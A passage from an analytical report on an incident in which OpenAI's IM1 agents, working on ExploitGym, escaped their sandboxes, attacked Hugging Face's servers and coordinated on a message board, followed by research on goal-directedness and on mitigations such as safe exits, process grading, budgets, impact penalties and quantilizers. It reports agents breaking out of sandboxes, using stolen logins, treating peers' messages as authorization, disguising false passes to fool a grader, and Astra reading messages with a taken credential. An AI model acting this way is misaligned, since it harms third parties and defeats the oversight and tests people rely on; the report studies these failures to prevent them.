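Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The gap tended to grow as training progressed, but it stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other. The pattern also extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to complete its task. The model's beliefs about what scorers reward had a much larger effect on whether it kept this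 promise in the late version than in the early one.

They also examined two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average gap on compact loops rose from 33 points to 86 after that training. Choosing a style of loop is not a hack, so learning to hack had also changed a quite different behavior. The gap grew far less for the other model, Kimi K2.5, which Redwood judged to have learned the hacking less deeply. This is good evidence that learned hacking can generalize, but two models are too few to show how often it does.

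A model can also hack without any such general aim. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to skip difficult tests. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that some motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* suggests that training on tasks instills goals at several levels: to succeed at the current task, to repeat the kinds of action that have led to success, and to gain generally useful abilities. If that is right, training produces both goals and habits, so they are not really competing explanations.

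The July agents acted much as a reward-seeking model would. Their belief about the scorer drove their behavior, and they kept working for days to satisfy a check that did not exist. An agent that cared about the purpose of the test would have had no reason to make a false pass look genuine. Still, no one has published a grader gap for IM1.

METR noticed that the agents put great effort into making their recorded actions look legitimate but showed no interest in disguising their recorded reasoning, although a scorer with the whole transcript could have read that too. This may also come from training. OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, so the agents may have learned that scorers ignore their reasoning. If so, they relied on that lesson without checking that it was true of this test. METR says they could also have picked up the idea from the ExploitGym paper.

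### Why agents gave up their own chances

An agent that pursues only its own score might join a message board, since other agents may have useful information. We would not expect it to ruin its own attempt at the task to help them, yet several agents did this or tried to.

METR describes one agent that still had a very large budget when others asked it to end its run early so that they could learn how the scorer worked. It hesitated, then agreed: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent had promised to risk losing the program it needed to attack. It spent two hours trying to put this off, until a third agent urged it to keep its word because the result could save hundreds of others. It appears to have gone ahead, though METR did not confirm this. A fourth agent volunteered for a test that might crash its machine. It never reported back, and its transcript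 ends right after the test.

Some of these agents believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the calculated flag, so they thought they had little to lose. But an agent that values only its own score has no reason to help others rather than do nothing, even if it has no chance of passing, because it gains nothing from what they learn after its run ends. An agent that chooses to help must also place some value on the other agents' success.

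Let x be the agent's own remaining chance of passing, n the number of agents it could help, d the increase in each one's chance, and w the value it places on another agent's pass compared with its own. Giving up its attempt is then worthwhile if:

w × n × d > x

If the agent has a 2 per cent chance of passing and 300 others would each gain 0.1 percentage points, their combined gain outweighs its own chance as long as it values another's pass at least about 7 per cent as much as its own. A very weak concern for others can therefore be enough when the group is large and the agent is unlikely to pass.

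The agents still took their own results into account. The one that first proposed gathering information from the scorer in this way prepared to do so itself, then withdrew minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its own task too high. But METR saw no sign of agents using what others had found while working only on their own tasks, and agents rarely traded help explicitly.

OpenAI suspects that this cooperation came from training. It trains its models to work in teams using a dedicated messaging tool, and it believes they carried this habit over to situations without one. During a training run that contributed to IM1, the overall rate of unapproved communication stayed roughly the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. The effects of training and of other agents are hard to separate, partly because IM1's training took place while the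 first message board was running, so some agents may have earned rewards with their peers' help.

Agents may also have mistaken one another's requests for instructions. When the agent that had paused before attacking Hugging Face received another agent's message to go ahead, it called the message an "authorization", although the sender had no authority to give one. This kind of deference could also restrain agents, so the group didn't only spread bad behavior. When one agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another refused because this would manipulate a real person, and the first agent obeyed. Its caution was oddly selective, though, because it would have sent the email from a machine that the agents had hacked.

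Peer influence best explains the size of the attack, since most agents on the board joined only after one of them had found a way in. It explains less well how agents first got out, because on 9 July two agents working on ExploitGym independently gained control of the machines that ran their sandboxes. OpenAI has also not said how often agents that never saw the board tried to break out, so there is no comparison group.

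### Did the agents know they were not allowed to do this?

METR checked between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs that agents understood they were going beyond their instructions. Agents often wrote that what they or others were doing was not intended, and METR saw none that concluded the attack was part of the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The sample is too small to estimate what share of the 700 attackers understood they were going beyond their instructions.

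A few agents withdrew. OpenAI quotes one that saw others running code on Hugging Face's servers, called it "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Another agent could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines but held back because of the ethical risk, though it kept using stolen logins to investigate. METR judged that ethical concerns rarely made a real difference to what agents did.

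METR also searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered telling a human. It found three to six, or at most about one in 200, and none of them did. One reasoned that reporting exposed logins was not its task. Others saw no way to contact anyone and didn't look for one. Some reported problems to the message board instead, as though the other agents were the proper authority.

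This silence is weaker evidence of indifference than it seems, because the agents had no user to talk to and no reporting tool, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the search, may have missed cases. But if many agents had seriously wanted to report the attack, more of them should have considered how to do it. An agent trained to finish tasks may not treat a security breach as its concern unless the task mentions it.

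The idea that the agents misunderstood what was allowed is therefore the weakest of the four explanations for what happened in July. It better explains some of the Irregular tests, where models had been told that everything was simulated. The July agents were mistaken about the scorer, but that doesn't explain why they were willing to break into another company to learn more about it.

### How well does "goal-directed" describe these models?

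Explaining the attack by the agents' goal assumes that they pursue goals fairly consistently. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". This differs from skill, since a weak model that does its best is fully goal-directed and a strong one that makes little effort is not. Their formula compares a model's actual result with the results of acting at random and of using its abilities fully:

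goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use of abilities − random)

One task is to build the tallest tower from two blocks. The model can measure each block any number of times, but every measurement has a random error of about 10 per cent. Suppose that two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, and that the model would reach 17 cm if it measured as well as it can but actually reaches 16.4 cm. It has gained 1.4 cm of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 0.7.

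Everitt and colleagues estimated what each model could do by testing the skills involved separately and simulating the result of combining them. They ran eight models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 30 times on each task, with three, four and five blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they measured the blocks fewer times when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Encouraging prompts helped only a little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score.

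These models are much older than IM1, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because they often invented the results of their own actions. The findings are therefore weak evidence of how persistent agents were in 2026. The formula is still useful for thinking about July because its result depends on the goal used. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted the calculated flags, so agents that spent days on anything else did far worse than they could have. The same agents might look highly goal-directed if measured by the score they believed they would get, but those that gave up their runs for others would not if measured by their own assigned tasks.

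A low score isn't always a fault, either. Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical principles require people to pursue goals only partially, such as making money without committing fraud. A high score reveals little about a model's motives. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a model with the wrong goals may still seem helpful, because good behavior can serve those goals too.

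Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, raise a different doubt. They ask whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by being a "hot mess" that pursues nothing in particular. To find out, they run the same model on the same task at least 30 times and divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that repeats from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. They measure incoherence as variance divided by total error. Two agents repairing the invoice program could each pass 24 of the 40 tests on average. If one fails the same 16 tests every time, its incoherence is 0. If the other has a 60 per cent chance of passing each test on any run, its incoherence is 0.6, although it makes as many errors on average.

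Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and safety questions. Failures were less coherent on tasks that took more reasoning or more actions. Those tasks were also harder, so the researchers compared shorter and longer runs on the same science question or software repair. The longer runs were still clearly less coherent, though about equally successful. Larger Qwen3 models became more coherent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

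When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. It rose only when a model happened to reason for longer than it usually did on the same question. Long reasoning may therefore be a symptom of incoherence rather than its cause, and the result doesn't show that a larger budget makes agents less coherent.

The measure also captures only how outcomes vary between runs, so it can miss a shared purpose. The July agents' behavior looks scattered when sorted by method, but most of it looks consistent when sorted by aim, because they were trying to get past the same imagined check.

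Hägele and colleagues believe that the targets in their tasks matched what the designers wanted, which limits their conclusion. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, consistent errors will dominate as models improve, because a better model would pursue the wrong target more reliably. IM1's training sometimes rewarded the wrong thing, so their results give little reason to expect its failures to be random.

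The July records contain both kinds of failure. Agents shared one broad aim for days, but they also overwrote one another's work, confused their identities and, in one agent's words, "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". "Goal-directed" fairly describes what most of them were trying to do, but it suggests more careful planning than many of them showed.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

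These explanations, except misunderstanding of the rules, can all be true together. An impossible task gives an agent a reason to look for another route. Training affects whether it looks or stops, and other agents affect how far it gets and which target it chooses. The agent quoted at the beginning of this section cited both its task and its peers.

It is not yet known how much each cause contributed. Since the incident, OpenAI has varied one relevant factor, the instructions and software given to agents. Agents compromised systems far less often with those used in its products. This shows that the trained tendency depends heavily on the setting, but it doesn't show where the tendency came from.

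A fuller experiment would vary whether the model comes from early or late in training, whether its task is possible, and whether it finds a recorded copy of the message board. Each of the eight combinations would get 200 runs, all on a network with no outside connection. Every sandbox would contain the same easy but forbidden way out, and researchers would count attempts to use it, so that differences in hacking skill wouldn't distort the result.

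Every comparison could then use all 1,600 runs, 800 on each side. If 10 per cent of agents tried the forbidden route on one side and 15 per cent on the other, the difference would be about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. If training created a habit, the late version should try the route more often than the early one, even when the task is possible. If agents reason from the goal, both versions should try it much more often when the task is impossible. If the board affects what agents do, a second recording in which agents urge one another to stop would show whether they follow their peers in general or only when it suits their task.

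OpenAI stopped all use of IM1 on 25 July and moved its saved versions into restricted storage, so only OpenAI could run this experiment on the model that led the attack.

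## What keeps a persistent agent within the bounds of its task?

The long-running OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's conjecture also spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox so that it could post a result publicly. OpenAI writes that the persistence that makes such models useful also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Its earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction. This prevented unwanted actions, but a model that stops easily will also abandon problems it could have solved, so a remedy that only makes agents give up sooner also makes them much less useful. The aim is an agent that stops when its only remaining options are forbidden and otherwise keeps working.

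Developers can try to keep a persistent agent within bounds by changing its task, reward, instructions, budget or method of choosing between plans. They also use isolation and monitoring to limit the damage when an agent strays, whatever its goal.

### Broken tasks and a way to stop

Removing impossible tasks takes away one of an agent's main reasons to look for an unintended route. Checking that a task is possible is easy when someone has a correct solution to run against the scorer. Some ExploitGym tasks may have no known solution, and repeated failures are weak evidence that a task is impossible, because an agent can also fail many times on a hard but solvable task. Deleting every task that no model has solved would also delete the hardest solvable ones, which are the most informative about a new model.

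Agents need an accepted way to report a broken task and stop, because developers will never catch every broken task. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but says that unstable infrastructure, subtle configuration mistakes and the scale of its training make it difficult to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, giving GPT-5 a phrase it could use to end the run and ask for human help substantially reduced its cheating. Since the July incident, OpenAI has been expanding its use of graders that reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

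The size of that reward matters. Let b be the agent's estimate of the chance that its task is broken, p its chance of an honest pass if the task is sound, and s the reward for correctly reporting a broken task. Suppose that a pass earns 1 and a false report earns nothing. Reporting then pays better than continuing if:

b × s > (1 − b) × p

With p at 0.3 and s at 0.5, the agent should report once it thinks the task is more than 37.5 per cent likely to be broken. Raising s to 1 lowers that threshold to 23 per cent, so the agent would also abandon more tasks it could have solved.

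This assumes that continuing on a broken task scores zero. Suppose instead that the agent can cheat on a broken task with a 50 per cent chance of success, and that the scorer gives a successful cheat full marks. Continuing on a broken task then has an expected score of 0.5, the same as an honest report, and continuing can still succeed if the task is sound, so the agent never does better by reporting. A safe exit therefore works as a training method only if the scorer also stops rewarding cheats.

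### Grading how the agent got there

A scorer that checks only the result can miss a good deal of damage. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 simulated office tasks, using a program to detect changes the user had not authorized. Agents made such changes in 15.2 per cent of all runs and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the goal. Ambiguous requests carried the most risk, but tasks without any ambiguity still averaged 8.4 per cent, so clearer requests alone would not have prevented all of these changes.

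OpenAI's new graders are meant to assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. This requires someone to decide in advance which actions are acceptable, which is feasible in a simulated office with a limited number of records but much harder on a real network, where some shortcuts are welcome.

Agents can also try to fool a grader of this kind. The July agents believed that a model would read their transcripts, so they worked for days to make a false pass look genuine. Imperfect grading still helps. If a grader catches nine cheats in ten, the cheat in the example above earns 0.05 on average, far less than the 0.5 for an honest report. But only the cheats that the grader misses earn a reward, so further training could teach the model to produce more of them.

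Another option is to reward shorter stretches of work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, describes "myopic" training, in which results beyond a limited time don't affect how the model is adjusted. Training then doesn't reward an agent for preparing a trick that only works much later. According to the report, Farquhar and colleagues found that this method, combined with feedback on whether an overseer approves of the agent's actions, can prevent multi-step reward hacking. They tested it on language-model agents, including in software development. The likely drawback is that an overseer may not approve of a good step whose value only becomes clear later, and long runs are useful partly because they can find such steps.

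### Stating the limits

The largest reduction any developer has reported came from changing an agent's setup. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often agents working on ExploitGym attack infrastructure outside their task. OpenAI compared the lightweight prompts it uses to test research models with the harness and system prompt from its products. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request, and the one in Codex encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. With the product setup, the rate of compromise could fall more than 100-fold.

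OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and has not published the underlying rates or the number of runs. It changed the harness and the prompt together, so the prompt's wording may explain only part of the reduction. The harness could have helped, for example, by making it easier to end a run. The phrase "can drop" also doesn't specify how typical the reduction was. It is unclear which product's setup OpenAI tested, because its technical report refers to ChatGPT's in one passage and Codex's in another.

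A 100-fold reduction may also be too little when a developer runs many agents. If the share of agents that attack something out of bounds fell from 50 per cent to 0.5 per cent, about five in 1,000 independent agents would still do so, and the chance of at least one doing so would be over 99 per cent. Agents can also influence one another, as in July, when hundreds followed one agent's discovery.

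A test by AISI better isolates the effect of the wording. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated world where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 per cent) when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. The prompt in AISI's July test had been similarly unclear about the internet.

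Astra often went beyond the scope of its task even after considering what that scope was. In a set of runs chosen as likely to elicit this behavior, it considered the scope every time. It often asked the user for permission too, but in some runs it went ahead after receiving only automated replies, a few of which it had recognized as automated. Telling an agent to ask first therefore works only if someone is available to answer. Astra also frequently considered that the world might be simulated, so it might behave better or worse on a real network.

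Instructions help some models much less than others. *Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that an instruction not to cheat on impossible coding problems reduced the rate of cheating from 37.5 to 20 per cent for Mythos Preview, but only from 45 to 37.5 per cent for Opus 4.6.

Agents may also follow instructions less reliably as a run gets longer. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. None of these experiments shows how well an agent follows a rule from the start of its task after several days of failed attempts.

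### Smaller budgets

A smaller budget gives an agent less time to stray, but also less time to finish its task. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) had agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt 300 software repairs under different limits on tool use. The agents solved 12 per cent of the problems with one to four turns of tool use, and 29 per cent with nine to twelve. The comparison isn't exact, because about half of the longer attempts also had secret instructions to add a security flaw.

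How much useful work a limit prevents depends on the task. The agent in the earlier example has a 0.1 per cent chance of an unintended pass on each attempt. Suppose its budget is cut from 1,000 attempts to 100.

| Task | Chance of an honest pass on each attempt | Outcome | 1,000 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately hard | 2% | Honest pass | 95% | 84% |
| Very hard | 0.1% | Honest pass | 43% | 9% |
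| Impossible | 0% | Unintended pass | 63% | 10% |

The cut greatly reduces the risk on the impossible task and only slightly lowers the agent's chance of success on the moderately hard one. On the very hard task it removes most of the agent's chance of success, and very hard tasks are the main reason to use long runs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* similarly expects a significant loss of performance from making agents optimize less, because such limits restrict all of an agent's planning and not only the harmful part. It doubts that they will be cost-effective.

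A token limit also doesn't change the agent's goal. An agent that aims for whatever the scorer will accept will still do so with a tenth of the tokens. In *SWE-Marathon*, attempted exploits used far fewer tokens than honest work on the same task, so a tight limit could stop an agent from finishing honestly but still leave it enough tokens to attempt an exploit. Token limits make the most sense for routine jobs, where an agent that hasn't finished early probably won't finish at all.

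### Penalties for side effects

An agent whose goal counts only a few features of the world has no reason to protect the rest. One proposed solution is to subtract a penalty from its reward for changing things, without listing everything it should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from this general form:

total reward = task reward − β × d

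Here d measures how far the agent has moved the world from a baseline, and β sets how heavily that change is penalized. A ban on irreversible changes would stop an agent from making an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. Under a penalty instead, the agent can break the eggs, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty, and still walk around a vase that it could smash to save a second or two.

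Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state of the world:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

S is the set of all states, and R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to state s, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1. Suppose a world has ten states: five versions of the invoice program, each with or without a colleague's files. An agent that does nothing could still reach all ten. If the agent deletes the files and can't restore them, it loses access to the five states that include them, so d = 5/10 = 0.5. Editing the program is reversible, so it adds nothing to d.

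In the earlier example, a plan that deleted the files had a 90.1 per cent chance of success and a harmless one had a 90 per cent chance. With a β of 0.1, the destructive plan is worth 0.901 − 0.05 = 0.851, so the agent chooses the harmless plan, which is worth 0.9.

The baseline is hard to choose. If it is the world as the agent found it, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds, such an agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to keep a customer from eating it. If the baseline is the world as it would be had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from the belt has a reason to collect the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, and predict what would follow from each to catch delayed effects.

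A more serious objection for the agents in this report is that relative reachability penalizes an agent only for making states harder to reach. An agent that breaks into a server and gets online can reach more states than before, so it incurs no penalty for the break-in itself. The measure also seems infeasible to compute for a real network, which has too many states. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in small grid worlds, not on language-model agents.

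Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose, penalizes gains as well. The designer supplies a set of extra reward functions, which can be random, and the agent pays for any change in how well it could pursue them:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect under extra function i after taking action a in state s, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

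Suppose the invoice agent's extra goals are to keep files available and to gather information from the web. If the agent does nothing, these are worth 10 and 2, a total of 12. Breaking into a server leaves the file goal at 10 but raises the information goal to 8. The penalty is this change of 6 divided by the original total of 12, or 0.5. If the break-in also raises the chance of passing the tests from 5 to 80 per cent, it is worthwhile for the agent unless the penalty's weight, λ, is above 1.5.

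Such a strong penalty may stop the agent from doing its job. In the grid worlds that Turner and colleagues used, any λ above 1 kept the agent from reaching its goal, because reaching it ended the run and left no chance to pursue the extra goals. At lower values of λ, agents could complete tasks while avoiding side effects that nobody had specified, even with as few as five random extra goals. The simplest version of the agent still disabled its off-switch, because its penalty compared outcomes only one step ahead and came to 1 instead of about 250.

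The main objection is that the penalty measures impact regardless of permission. The invoice agent would receive the same 0.5 penalty if its user had told it to go online. Overman and Bayati tried a related penalty on language-model agents, using other models' scores in place of the extra rewards. In a text-based game, it reduced ethical violations from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent with no loss of reward. At each step, their method picked the least harmful move from a short list as the agent's fallback, but an agent with a command line has no such list.

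### Choosing from the better plans

Goodhart's law is most dangerous when an agent picks the single highest-scoring plan. Jessica Taylor proposed an alternative called a quantilizer while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, gives the example of a system that has to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts with a distribution P of plans that people consider fairly safe, such as those a human might try. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction f. Leaving aside ties, which Turner's thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) handles precisely, the chance of choosing plan x is:

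P(x) / f if x is in the top fraction, and 0 otherwise

No plan becomes more than 1/f times as likely as it was under P, so the expected harm can rise by at most the same factor. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is disastrous but has the highest score. An agent that maximizes the score will choose it. A quantilizer with f at 10 per cent picks at random from the best 1,000 plans, so it has a 0.1 per cent chance of choosing the disastrous one.

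*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. It then raises the main difficulty, which is where a trusted distribution would come from. A model's own habits are the obvious candidate, but IM1's training had probably strengthened some of the habits a quantilizer is supposed to avoid.

Persistence increases the risk because small chances of disaster add up. An agent that makes 1,000 independent choices, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster, has a 63 per cent chance of at least one. The risk also rises when a task can't be completed as intended. If one plan in 1,000 passes by an unintended route and none passes by the intended one, the unintended plans all rank at the top. A quantilizer that picks at random from the best 1 per cent of plans then chooses one of them a tenth of the time.

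No one seems to have published a test of a true quantilizer on a language-model agent. The most similar method is soft best-of-n, which generates n candidates and usually, but not always, picks one with a high score. Khalaf and colleagues found that this kind of hedging reduces reward hacking when language models write single answers. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots, with 75 candidates for each choice. Without any selection, the robots completed 43.8 per cent of tasks safely. The better settings added 8 or 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of that gain. As with budgets, the method gains safety by relying less on the score, which is also what makes the agent useful.

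### Results after retraining

OpenAI has mainly relied on changing what models learn. After the problems with its long-running model, it trained the model to remember instructions better, and wrote in July 2026 that this kept the model aligned through longer runs. It gave no rates from before and after the training. The only test it described was of new safeguards around the model, so the results can't show how much the training helped. Some unwanted actions still got through in that test, though OpenAI judged them all minor. In one, the model found several stuck processes and tried to end every process it had permission to end, but the command timed out before it ran.

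After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced that it is building training tasks in which agents have to stay within their permissions after coming across exposed logins or persuasive peers, and others that teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorized sources. It released GPT-6 Astra in September with results from several new tests, mostly run without the model's production safeguards.

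| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked an off-limits service during very hard ExploitGym tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or refusal of access | 64% | 19% |
| Followed improper instructions on a simulated message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with a written policy on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |
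| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

The first test most closely resembles the July incident. OpenAI chose some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed a second copy of the flag in a nearby service that the agents were not supposed to attack. Astra never tried to take that copy, and it solved 1.3 per cent of the tasks without cheating. Astra's launch page describes what appears to be the same test and gives Sol's rate as 48 per cent, but does not explain the difference. OpenAI says it did not build training tasks to match this test, though it did penalize cheating and unauthorized actions elsewhere. If so, the result is some evidence that what Astra learned from those penalties carried over to a new situation.

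The office results allow a rough comparison between instructions and training. A written policy cut Sol's rate of unwanted outcomes by more than half. Changing the model without adding the policy cut the rate by about four fifths, and adding the policy as well made little further difference.

Sol was a fairly weak baseline, because OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5.6 tended more than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended. Astra differs from Sol in many other ways, and OpenAI changed several stages of training at once, so the results don't show which change helped. The count of serious flags is reliable only if the models' written reasoning is a fair record of what they were doing.

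Astra may have behaved better partly because it suspected it was being tested. In the coding tasks, its reasoning showed this suspicion in 9.6 per cent of runs, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. Even without the tasks where either model showed suspicion, Astra had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol, so openly stated suspicion can't explain that improvement. In Apollo Research's own tests, Astra showed suspicion in about half of its runs at the highest reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior in those tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

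AISI's result is a stronger reason for caution. Astra never touched the off-limits service in OpenAI's test, but it attacked outside targets in 12 per cent of AISI's runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet. A score of zero on one kind of temptation is evidently a poor guide to how a model will respond to another. AISI's published findings give no figure for Sol, so Astra may still be an improvement on it.

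The remaining serious flags came from ordinary work. When asked to find out why users were getting duplicate notifications, Astra took a credential from a running service and used it to read messages without asking permission. Searching for credentials was one of the few behaviors that OpenAI flagged more often in Astra than in Sol.
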